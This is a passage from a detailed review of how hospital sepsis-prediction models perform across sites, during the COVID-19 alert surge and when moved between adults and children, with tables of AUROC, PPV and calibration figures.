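General-purpose fixes have not worked well, which is a reason to find out why a particular model does worse. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five training methods designed to make models work at new hospitals, using 334,812 intensive care stays from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. None consistently did better than pooling the records of several hospitals. Pooling reduced the loss of accuracy, but the pooled models often overestimated risk and needed recalibration.

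The same study shows how an external validation can miss a loss in performance. At a hospital in Boston, a sepsis model trained on the eICU database, which covers 208 American hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.77, while a model trained on the Boston hospital's own records reached 0.82. A validation that only compared the eICU model's 0.77 in Boston with its 0.75 on eICU patients would have missed this gap.

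### The Epic Sepsis Model in nine hospitals

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues got each hospital's figures from the researchers.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
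|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals A and B, where its predictions were close to chance, had almost 60% of the study's sepsis cases.

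A higher rate of sepsis can't lower the AUROC by itself. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. In a hospital full of healthy people recovering from minor operations, a patient with low blood pressure and failing kidneys stands out. In a cancer centre, many patients without sepsis have abnormal blood counts, fast pulses and damaged organs, so they also get high scores. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

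The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the 800,000 encounters might suggest, because the comparison covers only nine hospitals. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80 across all nine, but −0.21 without hospitals A and B. The model did badly at hospital H, which had an average sepsis rate. Hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have more patients with cancer or multiple illnesses, and nine hospitals are too few to tell which of these matters most. The newer Epic model loosely fits the pattern, since its AUROC in the four-system validation was highest where sepsis was rarest.

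Even models with similar accuracy can give different scores to the same patient. In *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained hourly severity scores on intensive care patients with sepsis in Boston and, separately, in Atlanta. Each set of scores predicted deaths about equally well at its own site. But the median correlation between the two scores over a patient's stay was only 0.54 for Boston patients and 0.59 for Atlanta patients, compared with about 0.9 between models trained at the same site. For roughly one patient in seven or eight, the correlation was negative, so one score tended to rise as the other fell. The study tested severity scores, not alerts, but a doctor using such a score to see whether treatment was working could draw opposite conclusions depending on where the model was trained.

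### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a much better result for Duke's model in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. They ran it on past records of 205,005 emergency encounters in 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a non-profit hospital system in north-east Ohio. The records came from four emergency departments, two in hospitals and two freestanding. Duke had trained the model on its records from 2014 and 2015, so both the place and the period were new. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results at thresholds that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

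| Emergency department | Encounters | AUROC | PPV | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City (hospital) | 121,131 | 0.92 | 24% | 3.9 h |
| Barberton (hospital) | 48,244 | 0.91 | 23% | 3.7 h |
| Green (standalone) | 22,893 | 0.96 | 16% | 4.9 h |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 12,737 | 0.93 | 20% | 3.4 h |

The AUROC was above 0.9 at every site, and the model performed similarly for Black and White patients. Valan and colleagues credit the diversity of the training records, in which 30% of patients were Black. They did not test that explanation by comparing the model with one trained on a less diverse group.

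The patients and the design of the test may also have helped. Only 3.4% of the encounters involved sepsis, and in the nine-hospital study a model did best where sepsis rates were low. (Valan and colleagues cite that study but reverse its finding, associating low sepsis rates with a worse AUROC.) Valan and colleagues used the Duke team's existing definition of sepsis, so a difference in labels could not reduce accuracy. That definition requires an order for a blood culture, so a doctor already suspected infection by the time a case counted. They also left out patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival.

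Most alerts would still have been false, and Green had the lowest PPV despite having the highest AUROC. If Green had required a PPV of 20%, the alert would have caught only 27% of its sepsis cases, compared with 76% at Akron City.

The alert workload is uncertain because the preprint gives both 7 and 29 alerts a day for Akron City, in different passages, at a PPV of 20%. The higher figure is more plausible. Summa's four sites together had about nine or ten sepsis cases a day, and catching two-thirds of them at that PPV would take more than 30 alerts a day. The lower figures for the four sites add up to only 13.

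### The COVID-19 alert surge

A hospital's patients can change faster than anyone can retest a model. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) calculated how many alerts the original Epic model would generate at a threshold of 6, counting at most one per patient per day. They aligned the 24 hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
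|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If daily alerts had stayed at 953, the drop in inpatients would have raised the share of patients with an alert from 9% to 14%. The share reached 21% because the patients who remained or arrived were sicker.

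For a nurse looking after five beds, this would have meant going from about one alert every two days to one every day. Her patients were also more likely to need urgent care, as over a quarter of people hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. She might have learned nothing new from a correct alert about a patient who was visibly struggling to breathe. The alert could also prompt the wrong response, because hospitals designed their sepsis protocols mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat a virus.

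The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported getting too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have become more or less reliable during the surge. The surge clearly increased the burden, but the study does not show that nurses became desensitised, because it did not record how staff responded.

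A model can rank patients with a new disease by risk as accurately as it ranks others. In the studies that Patel and colleagues collected, the Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan both for patients with COVID-19 and for those without it, although 21% of the patients with COVID-19 deteriorated, compared with 4% of the others. In a different group of 500 patients with COVID-19, the index had an AUROC of 0.63.

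### When an alert changes its own data

An alert that works changes patients' outcomes, and so changes the records a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 40 patients a month would develop organ failure from sepsis without an alert. The alert fires in time for 30 of them and also fires for 70 other patients, so its PPV is 30% and its sensitivity is 75%.

Doctors now act on the alerts, and early antibiotics prevent organ failure in 10 of the 30 correctly flagged patients. Those 10 never meet the criteria for sepsis, so their alerts count as false alarms. In the records, only 20 of the 100 alerts are correct and there are 30 cases of sepsis in total, so the PPV appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%.

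Alerts can also raise the measured PPV and sensitivity. Some of the 70 patients without sepsis will have organ trouble for another reason, such as a recent operation. If the alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them, researchers may count them as infected. Ten such patients would bring the PPV back to 30% and the sensitivity back to 75%. The alert would appear to have changed nothing, although 20 patients would have a different label than they would have had without it.

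Predictions of intensive care transfer have the same problem. An alert looks correct if it leads a doctor to transfer the patient as a precaution, and looks wrong if the doctor treats the patient successfully on the ward.

Retraining can turn this error in the records into an error in the model. The new records include patients with a rising pulse and worsening kidneys who were treated promptly and did not develop sepsis. Their treatment makes those signs look less dangerous, so a formula fitted to these records will give the next patient who has them a lower score. That patient may get no alert and may be treated late. Butler and colleagues note more generally that a revised treatment protocol can change the link between patients' features and their outcomes.

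It is uncertain how much this affects sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues reported steady sepsis rates in the four-system validation, but that doesn't settle the question. The older Epic model sent alerts until the newer one replaced it, so the comparison was between two live alerts, and effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The most reliable solution is to keep a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the software calculates scores without showing them to staff. Researchers could test and retrain the model on that group. Withholding the alert is easier to justify if nobody has shown that it helps patients, though a hospital that is confident in its alert will object.

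### What a hospital can check

According to Wong and colleagues, health systems often introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used its newer sepsis model, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

A hospital can first run the software silently, so that it scores current patients but sends no alerts. This tests the model on local equipment and recording habits without alerts affecting the outcomes. Tuttle and colleagues tested the newer Epic model this way at Tufts and found that repeated alerts performed badly before any reached a clinician. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial in which front-line staff also judge whether the flagged patients should be reviewed.

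A silent trial needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, that means about 11,000 encounters. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months in the four-system validation, so a hospital of that size would need about five weeks. A small hospital might need a year or more.

A hospital can also use data from the silent trial to set its own alert threshold. The evidence that hospitals need to do this is strong, since the threshold at which the newer Epic model reached the same sensitivity varied widely across four health systems. But changing the threshold doesn't improve how well a model ranks patients by risk. At hospital A in the nine-hospital study, where the AUROC was 0.54, any threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases would probably have set off alerts for about half of the patients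 without sepsis.

After launch, alert volume is the easiest thing to monitor because staff can count alerts the same day, without deciding who had sepsis. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9–10% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. A rule to investigate any share above 12% would have triggered in the third week after that case, when Michigan's alerts were still on. When the share rises, staff still have to find out whether the alerts are wrong or the patients are sicker.

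Monitoring PPV comes closer to measuring accuracy, but it is slower and easier to misread. Reviewers have to establish who had sepsis and consistently count either patients or alerts. PPV also fluctuates when there are few alerts. If the true PPV is 20%, a month with 30 alerts could easily give a figure from 6% to 34%. A hospital should also track the rate of sepsis, since a change in it shifts the PPV. PPV covers only patients with alerts, so the hospital also has to review some patients without alerts to estimate how many cases the model misses.

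Monitoring is useful only if someone has the authority to switch the alert off. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals must be able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly. Michigan's pause shows that this is feasible, but the researchers did not compare outcomes, so we don't know whether patients were better or worse off. The hospital probably lost little by pausing the alert, because the earlier Michigan validation found that it seldom flagged sepsis that doctors had failed to treat in time. A hospital with a more accurate alert would lose more and would need another way to screen its patients during the pause.

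## What happens when a model moves between adults and children?

A model fitted to one age group usually does worse in another. In intensive care records from a Chinese children's hospital, a model that predicted death had an AUROC of 0.94 in children aged two and over but 0.73 in younger ones. Refitting the model on younger children recovered about two-thirds of the loss, while adjusting their vital signs for age recovered less than a third. This evidence is about predicting death, and few studies have tested an adult sepsis model on children.

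### A healthy baby under adult rules

A healthy six-month-old typically has a heart rate of about 130 beats a minute and takes about 40 breaths a minute. Both rates fall during childhood, while blood pressure rises. The baby's two rates alone meet the adult SIRS criteria, which set limits of 90 and 20. An alert that used these criteria would fire for nearly every infant in the hospital, so it would not help staff identify which ones were ill.

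Adult thresholds can also miss danger. A heart rate of 70 is normal in an adult but dangerously slow in a newborn, and the SIRS criteria have no lower limit for heart rate.

Blood tests have the same problem. *Children are small adults (when properly normalized)* (Marassi, Socia and colleagues, 2023) lists age-specific cut-offs for creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The table shows how many of SOFA's 4 kidney points a patient gets at each age for a creatinine level of 1.1 mg/dL.

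| Age | Kidney points |
|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 2 |
| 1 to 11 months | 3 |
| 12 to 23 months | 3 |
| 2 to 4 years | 2 |
| 5 to 11 years | 2 |
| 12 to 17 years | 1 |
| Adult | 0 |

This level is normal in an adult but indicates serious kidney damage in a one-year-old, who has much less muscle and so produces less creatinine. Newborns get fewer points than older babies, partly because they still have some of their mother's creatinine in their blood.

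Researchers have therefore adapted SOFA for children. MDedge's *Pediatric version of SOFA effective* reports that an age-adjusted version predicted hospital deaths among 6,303 critically ill patients aged 21 or younger at least as well as other organ dysfunction scores for children.

A model can take age as an input, but it learns only from the ages in its records. If the youngest patient was 18, the records don't show what a heart rate of 130 means at six months. Models built for children depend heavily on this information. *Development and validation of an early warning tool for sepsis and decompensation* (Ehwerhemuepha, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) describes a model fitted to 537,837 visits to a children's emergency department. Age and heart rate were its two most important predictors.

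### Different illnesses, tests and outcomes

Adults and children would still differ as patients even if every reading were adjusted for age. *Combining adult with pediatric patient data to develop a clinical decision support* (Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues, 2022) compared about 39,500 adults with about 2,700 children who had planned surgery at Duke. High blood pressure appeared in the records of 45% of the adults and 5% of the children. Knee replacements made up 9% of the adults' operations and none of the children's. A model that gets much of its accuracy from such entries has little useful information about a child.

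Outcome rates also differ between adults and children. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024), 0.6% of inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto died, compared with 3.6% of adult inpatients in Boston. A model that predicted deaths at the adult rate would overestimate the children's risk about sixfold. At Duke, however, children had the higher rate of intensive care admission after surgery, at 37% compared with 14% for adults. An adult model could therefore predict too many deaths and too few intensive care admissions for the same group of children.

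Children's records also have gaps for different reasons than adults' records do. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard, 2026) links the many missing values in paediatric intensive care to the variety of illnesses and the difficulty of taking samples from small patients. A missing lactate result in an adult's record may mean that no doctor was worried, while in a baby's record it may mean that the doctor wanted to avoid taking more blood.

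Sometimes the predicted event itself is less common in children. Raehse and colleagues studied models that suggest when doctors could reduce antibiotic treatment. Such models for adults often target the switch from a drip to tablets or syrup, which doctors make less often in children.

The definition of sepsis also changes with age. The Phoenix criteria, which *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* summarises, leave out two organs that SOFA counts, the liver and kidneys. An infected patient with only kidney failure can therefore have sepsis at 18 but not at 17. A hospital that moves an adult model to children has to decide which definition to test it against.

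### Older children and infants in one hospital

In *The pediatric transfer gap*, Yeo, So and Youm (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when moved between age groups. They used records of 10,194 patients from the Pediatric Intensive Care database (PIC), which comes from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. The models predicted death from summaries of heart rate, temperature, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation.

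The researchers trained models on children aged two and over (3,062 patients) and applied them unchanged to children under two (7,132 patients). They then retrained the models on half of the younger group. The table gives the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age 2 and over | Age 2 and over | 0.940 |
| Age 2 and over | Under 2 | 0.725 |
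| Under 2 | Under 2 | 0.867 |

The move between age groups accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.215 fall in AUROC. Even a model trained on younger children reached only 0.867, so deaths in this group seem harder to predict from four vital signs whatever the training data. That explains the other third. Using a model trained on older children lowered the AUROC further, from 0.867 to 0.725.

Calibration also got worse. Yeo and colleagues measured it by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual death rates across groups of patients with similar predicted risk, weighted by group size. The error was 0.01 or less in the older children and 0.142 in the younger ones, an average gap of about 14 percentage points. Retraining brought the error back below 0.01.

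Yeo and colleagues tested whether the loss arose because the model had learned a rule about age that failed for ages absent from its training data. When they removed age from the inputs, the gap stayed at 0.215, so the loss must come mainly from the vital signs.

They also adjusted heart rate and respiratory rate for age. The usual method is to express a reading as the number of standard deviations from the average for that age. Suppose that healthy six-month-olds have an average heart rate of 130 with a standard deviation of 15, and healthy adults an average of 75 with a standard deviation of 12. A heart rate of 160 in the baby and 99 in the adult are then both two standard deviations above average, so the model receives the same value for each.

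This adjustment reduced the gap from 0.215 to 0.152, so different normal ranges for these two signs seem to explain about 30% of it. The rest may arise because the same deviation can mean different things at different ages. For example, some babies with heart defects have low oxygen saturation until they have surgery, so a low reading is expected in them but would be an emergency in a healthy ten-year-old.

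The model performed worst on the youngest patients. Its AUROC fell steadily as age decreased, from 0.992 in preschool children to 0.587 in neonates, whom it ranked only slightly better than guessing. A single AUROC for all children would hide this difference.

### From adult to paediatric intensive care

In a second experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained models on 63,203 adults in intensive care in Boston and applied them to the Chinese children. The models used vital signs from each patient's first 24 hours. The average heart rates of the two groups were 2.75 standard deviations apart, and the average respiratory rates were 3.06 standard deviations apart. If the readings in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the average child's heart rate would be higher than that of 99.7% of the adults.

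Moving a model between adults and children mainly worsened its calibration. The expected calibration error rose to as much as 0.285. An error of that size could mean, for example, that a group of children with a predicted 35% risk of death had an actual death rate of 6.5%. An alert with a threshold chosen for adults could therefore fire for a large share of children who were in no danger. The models' ability to rank patients by risk declined less than in the comparison between older and younger children, and the decline varied with the type of model.

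The structure of the models may explain that variation. A decision tree splits patients at values in its training data, so a tree trained on adults might put every heart rate above 120 in a single group. It would then give the same risk to a healthy baby with a heart rate of 130 and a very sick one with a rate of 200. A logistic regression raises the predicted risk with each extra beat per minute, so it would overestimate the risk for both babies but could still rank them correctly.

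The adult experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of age because the hospital, country and death rate also changed. Yeo and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the comparison within the Chinese hospital, where only the age group changed. As a result, the largest loss in performance they measured is between groups of children and does not show how much an adult model's performance drops.

A sepsis alert could lose more or less accuracy than these models did, because it uses laboratory results as well as vital signs and updates its score throughout the stay. It also predicts an illness that doctors can treat if they find it early, while some of the children who died may have had conditions that no warning could have changed. No clinician saw a prediction in either experiment, so the study can't show whether staff would have noticed that the scores were wrong.

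### Why recalibration can't restore the ranking

The simplest fix is recalibration, which adjusts each score to match local event rates. It can correct predicted risks that are too high or too low for a whole group, but it doesn't change which patients score higher than others.

Suppose a model trained on adults scores two babies. A healthy baby who is crying has a heart rate of 170, and the model gives him a 40% risk of death. A critically ill newborn's heart rate has fallen to 75, and the model gives her a 5% risk because 75 is normal for an adult. If the model's predictions for babies are ten times too high on average, a hospital could correct the average by dividing them all by ten. The two risks would become 4% and 0.5%, but the healthy baby would still rank above the critically ill one. Any alert threshold low enough to catch her would also flag him and other healthy babies who are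 crying.

The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC hasn't either. To rank these two babies correctly, the formula must raise the predicted risk when a newborn's heart rate is slow. This requires retraining the model, or at least giving it different inputs.

Consistent with this reasoning, Yeo and colleagues found that recalibration alone corrected the calibration error but did not restore the AUROC. Recalibration may still help an adult model that ranks children well but overestimates their risk. Overestimated risk was the main problem in the adult experiment.

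A hospital can also recalibrate the model separately for each age group. This can improve the ranking in a mixed population, because a two-month-old and a ten-year-old with the same original score may get different risk estimates. But it can't improve the ranking among two-month-olds, because their scores are all converted the same way.

Another option is to set a separate alert threshold for each group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compared this with separate recalibration on computer-generated patient data. Separate thresholds narrowed the differences in error rates between groups in all 48 test runs, while separate recalibration did so in 19. Because the data were artificial and the groups differed in many ways besides age, the results are weak evidence of how well either approach would work in a children's hospital. Separate thresholds also can't help much where the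 model ranks patients poorly, as it did for neonates.

### Seizures and leukaemia

Other medical models have also lost accuracy when moved between age groups. In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect the start of a seizure in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They used recordings from 5,076 patients at Stanford's children's hospital and 7,363 at its adult hospital, and tested each model on the age group it wasn't trained on. The table shows how much the AUROC fell.

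| Length of recording | Trained on children, used on adults | Trained on adults, used on children |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 60 seconds | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Accuracy fell both when a model moved from adults to children and when it moved from children to adults, but which drop was larger depended on the length of the recording. Saab and colleagues suggest that one reason short clips are easier to classify in children is that children more often have seizures that involve the whole brain at once, while adults more often have seizures that start in one area and develop slowly. A model trained on children may therefore miss the early part of an adult's seizure.

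Besides differing in age, the children and adults were in separate hospitals, where different staff marked the seizures. A change of hospital can reduce a model's performance as much as a change of age group. On the Stanford recordings, a model trained at Temple University Hospital had an AUROC 0.24 lower than Stanford's own model, although the Temple model's smaller training set probably contributed.

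*International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* (Turki, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that uses routine blood results to tell which of three types of acute leukaemia a patient has. French researchers had developed the model on adults. Among 1,746 children, its AUROC for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common type in childhood, was 0.75. After the model was retrained on children, it reached 0.95 in a test group of 277.

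The improvement is large, but most of it may not come from correcting for age. Turki and colleagues compare the children's AUROC of 0.75 with 0.92 at the adult hospital where the model did best. Across all the adults in the study, the AUROC for this leukaemia was 0.79, only 0.04 higher than the children's. The model transferred poorly to many hospitals, and retraining it on the new hospitals' patients might have helped adults as well. The researchers did not retrain it on adults, so we can't separate the effect of correcting for age from that of adapting to new hospitals.

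The original model still worked in children for acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rarer type, with an AUROC of 0.90 in Riyadh and 0.97 in Suzhou. This type disturbs blood clotting in a distinctive way that may look similar at any age. But the study included only 24 children with it, so these figures are uncertain.

### Can age-adjusted sepsis data cross the gap?

Marassi and colleagues argue that sepsis has the same underlying biology in children and adults, and that a model can move between them if its inputs measure how far each patient is from normal. They converted laboratory results and vital signs into a continuous, age-adjusted version of SOFA. A 15-month-old with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL gets 3 points under the ordinary score for children, but 3.33 under the continuous version, because the result is partway between the cut-offs for 3 and 4 points.

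They trained one model on children from the PIC database and another on adults from the Boston database, then tested each on both groups. They report accuracy, the share of hourly records that a model correctly classified as septic or not septic. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many records were septic, so the last column shows the accuracy of labeling every record septic.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Always answering "septic" |
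|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Children | 84% | 53% |
| Adults | Children | 77% | 53% |
| Adults | Adults | 95% | 93% |
| Children | Adults | 80% | 93% |

The transfer from children to adults is less convincing than the reverse, although Marassi and colleagues present it as their main success. The model trained on children was 80% accurate on adult records, but the researchers had labelled 93% of those records septic, so calling every adult septic would have been more accurate. On children's records, the model trained on adults was only seven percentage points less accurate than one trained on children, and clearly better than giving every record the same answer.

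The study doesn't show that age adjustment made the difference, because Marassi and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on unadjusted data. A model could also do well by recognising that a child was in intensive care, because for children with a diagnosis code for sepsis, the researchers counted the hours before admission to intensive care as free of sepsis and the hours after it as septic. The adult database had no records from before intensive care, so the researchers took non-septic records from 10,000 other patients. The task therefore differed between the age groups. Marassi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sepsis is controversial.

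Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, call these results the strongest evidence in their review that age adjustment matters. However, they report the 95% as an accuracy in children, when it was the adult model's accuracy in adults. The highest accuracy in children was 84%, from the model trained on children.

Marassi and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yeo and colleagues, since in both studies a model trained on patients of the right age did better than one from another age group, even after age adjustment. Age adjustment is still worth doing, because it closed part of the gap in the one study that measured its effect. But an age-adjusted adult model would probably still do worse on children than a model trained on them.

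### Training on adults and children together

Sabharwal and colleagues asked whether adding adults to the training data improves a model for children. Duke wanted the model to predict which patients would need intensive care or a ventilator after planned surgery. The researchers trained some models on 1,815 children and others on a combined group of 27,182 patients, mostly adults. They tested all the models on 894 other children.

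| Model | Intensive care: combined | Intensive care: children only | Ventilator: combined | Ventilator: children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| Regression | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.860 |
| Regression with age interactions | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.860 |

The figures are AUROCs. The combined data made no clear difference for the random forest, but adding adults made the ordinary regression's predictions for children worse.

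The regression gives each factor one coefficient for all patients. If high body weight raises an adult's risk and low body weight raises a baby's, one coefficient can't fit both, and adults largely determine it because there are far more of them. A random forest can first split patients by age and then apply different rules to each group. The third model added interaction terms, which let each factor's coefficient change with age, and recovered some of the lost performance.

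The combined model and the children's model had similar AUROCs but performed differently once a threshold was applied. The researchers set the threshold for "high risk" of needing a ventilator so that half of the flagged patients should need one. Among the children in the test, only 36% of those flagged by the combined random forest needed a ventilator, compared with 46% for the children's model. A hospital that uses a combined model should therefore check its thresholds on children separately.

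This study is consistent with the transfer gap, because the combined model was also trained on children's data. It shows that including adults in the training data doesn't necessarily harm a flexible model. However, adding more than 25,000 adults to a training set of fewer than 2,000 children gave little or no benefit.

### Adult records as a starting point

Adult data may be more useful for the early stages of training. Guo and colleagues studied foundation models for patient records, which first learn general patterns from a large collection of records, such as which diagnoses, tests and drugs tend to occur together. This stage, called pretraining, doesn't require anyone to label the outcomes. Researchers then fit a small formula on top of the model for each prediction they want to make.

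One of these models was trained only on data from adults in Boston. Guo and colleagues used it at SickKids, where the median patient was seven years old, to predict eight outcomes: death, a long stay, readmission and five abnormal blood results. They fitted the final formulas to data from SickKids patients in every case. The averages in the table come from the results for each outcome.

| Model | Average AUROC | AUROC for death |
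|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained at SickKids | 0.853 | 0.893 |
| Pretrained on Boston adults | 0.851 | 0.885 |
| Pretrained on Boston adults, then on SickKids records | 0.886 | 0.946 |
| Pretrained on SickKids records only | 0.899 | 0.968 |

Without further pretraining, the adult model did about as well as a conventional model trained on children. Further pretraining on SickKids records brought it close to a foundation model pretrained on those records alone. Some of what a model learns from adults must therefore be useful for children. But the SickKids-only foundation model still had the best average result, and every model in the table was trained on children's outcomes before testing, so the results support adapting an adult model to children but not using one unchanged.

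### How many children a hospital needs

A children's hospital may not have enough records to train a model from scratch, so it matters how much local data is needed to adapt an existing one. Yeo and colleagues closed most of the transfer gap by retraining on about 180 younger children, 5% of those available. Guo and colleagues found that a model pretrained at Stanford and then further on SickKids records needed only 128 labelled examples to match the conventional model's average AUROC.

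These numbers make the task look easier than it is. Half of the 128 examples were patients who had the outcome. SickKids, where 0.6% of inpatients died, would need about 11,000 admissions to find 64 deaths. The model had also been trained on many unlabelled SickKids records beforehand.

Sepsis is rare enough to cause the same difficulty. In the PIC database, 296 of 12,749 patients had a diagnosis code for it. A random sample of 180 such patients would include about four with sepsis, far too few to fit or test an alert. A hospital would have to collect cases over several years or share data with other hospitals. It would also need enough cases in each age band, since a model retrained mostly on toddlers could still fail in newborns.

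### Direct tests of adult sepsis alerts in children

None of these studies took a sepsis alert that hospitals use for adults and ran it on children. The experiment by Marassi and colleagues comes closest, but it classified old records rather than predicting sepsis before it began. Ganatra and colleagues call it the only test of transfer between children and adults in the literature. Their search covered only studies that used the PIC database and ended in November 2025, so it can't rule out other tests.

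An unmodified adult alert will probably do badly in infants, because their normal vital signs differ from those of adults, and the results for deaths also suggest this. This is less certain for teenagers, whose vital signs are close to those of adults. For the alerts that hospitals actually use, the size of the drop in performance is unknown at any age.

### What "paediatric" covers

A hospital that buys a model for children needs to know which children its developers included. "Paediatric" meant patients up to 18 in the Duke study and up to 21 in the test of the age-adjusted SOFA score. Saab and colleagues left out premature babies and others whose heads were too small for the full set of electrodes.

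Patients' typical ages vary even more than the age limits. The PIC patients in Raehse and colleagues' study had a median age of ten months, while the median at SickKids was seven years. Two models could both have a good AUROC "in children" even if one model's data came mostly from infants and the other's mostly from schoolchildren.

Some studies state the age range they cover. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* covers emergency patients from two months to under 18 years. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) lists age-adjusted vital signs among the main predictors in that research. A hospital could use the stated limits to stop such software from scoring a three-week-old, an age at which nobody has tested it. But the limits don't show how many patients of each age the developers tested, so the hospital should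 also ask for the AUROC, calibration and number of sepsis cases in each age band.

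## How do alerts built for children perform in use?

Models built for children can rank patients by risk well, but in emergency departments nearly all their alerts are false because so few children there develop sepsis. At a threshold that catches 90% of cases, the largest model would flag 59 children for each one who went on to have sepsis. On wards and in intensive care, where serious illness is more common, between one in 14 and one in six flagged children has the predicted event. Staff have mostly accepted alerts that fire rarely, although a randomised trial found that one such alert did not speed up treatment.

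### A good model for a rare illness

Training a model on children keeps it from mistaking a baby's normal pulse for a danger sign, but doesn't change how rare sepsis is. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* is a study by the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American emergency departments. The researchers fitted their models to 1.6 million visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on another 719,298 from 2021 and 2022.

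The models use data from the first four hours of a visit to predict whether a child will meet the Phoenix criteria for sepsis within 48 hours. The researchers excluded children who already met the criteria in those four hours, so the models have to identify children who still look well enough for an ordinary ward, or even to go home. The better of the two types of model had an AUROC of 0.94.

The positive likelihood ratio helps show what such a model means for one child. It is how many times more often the alert fires for children who will develop sepsis than for children who won't. PECARN reports a specificity of 80.7% at the threshold that catches 90% of cases, so the alert also fires for 19.3% of children without sepsis. Dividing 90 by 19.3 gives about 4.7, in line with the published ratio of 4.67.

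As with the adult alerts, an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by this ratio. In the test group, 0.37% of visits led to sepsis, or odds of 1 to 269. After an alert, the odds are 4.67 to 269, or about 1 to 58. One flagged child in 59 will therefore develop sepsis, a PPV of 1.7%. This matches PECARN's own figure of 59 alerts for each true case.

The PPV is low because sepsis is rare, not because the model is weak. The adult emergency models that Zhang and colleagues pooled had a likelihood ratio of about 5, only slightly higher than PECARN's. If sepsis were as common among the children as it was in the four adult health systems that tested the newer Epic model (3.3%), the same PECARN alert would have a PPV of 14%.

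A department with 200 such visits a day would get about 39 alerts a day, with one correct alert every day and a half. The model would need a specificity of 97% to raise its positive predictive value (PPV) to 10% without missing more cases. The Children's Hospital Association reports 45 to 68 evaluations per true case for the study's models. The lower number corresponds to the study's highest likelihood ratio, 6.18, and still means a PPV of only 2.2%.

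Whether 59 alerts per case is too many depends on what staff must do in response. A 1.7% risk is a poor reason to give a child antibiotics, but it could justify another set of vital signs before discharge. Elizabeth Alpern, who led the study, told the Children's Hospital Association that the aim is to make teams reconsider a child who seems low-risk, and that workload and alarm fatigue would have to be considered. The association's article adds that the models are not ready to be used as stand-alone alerts.

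When the model does not alert, a child's estimated risk falls from about 1 in 270 to about 1 in 2,200. But the risk was already low, and the model would still miss one case in ten.

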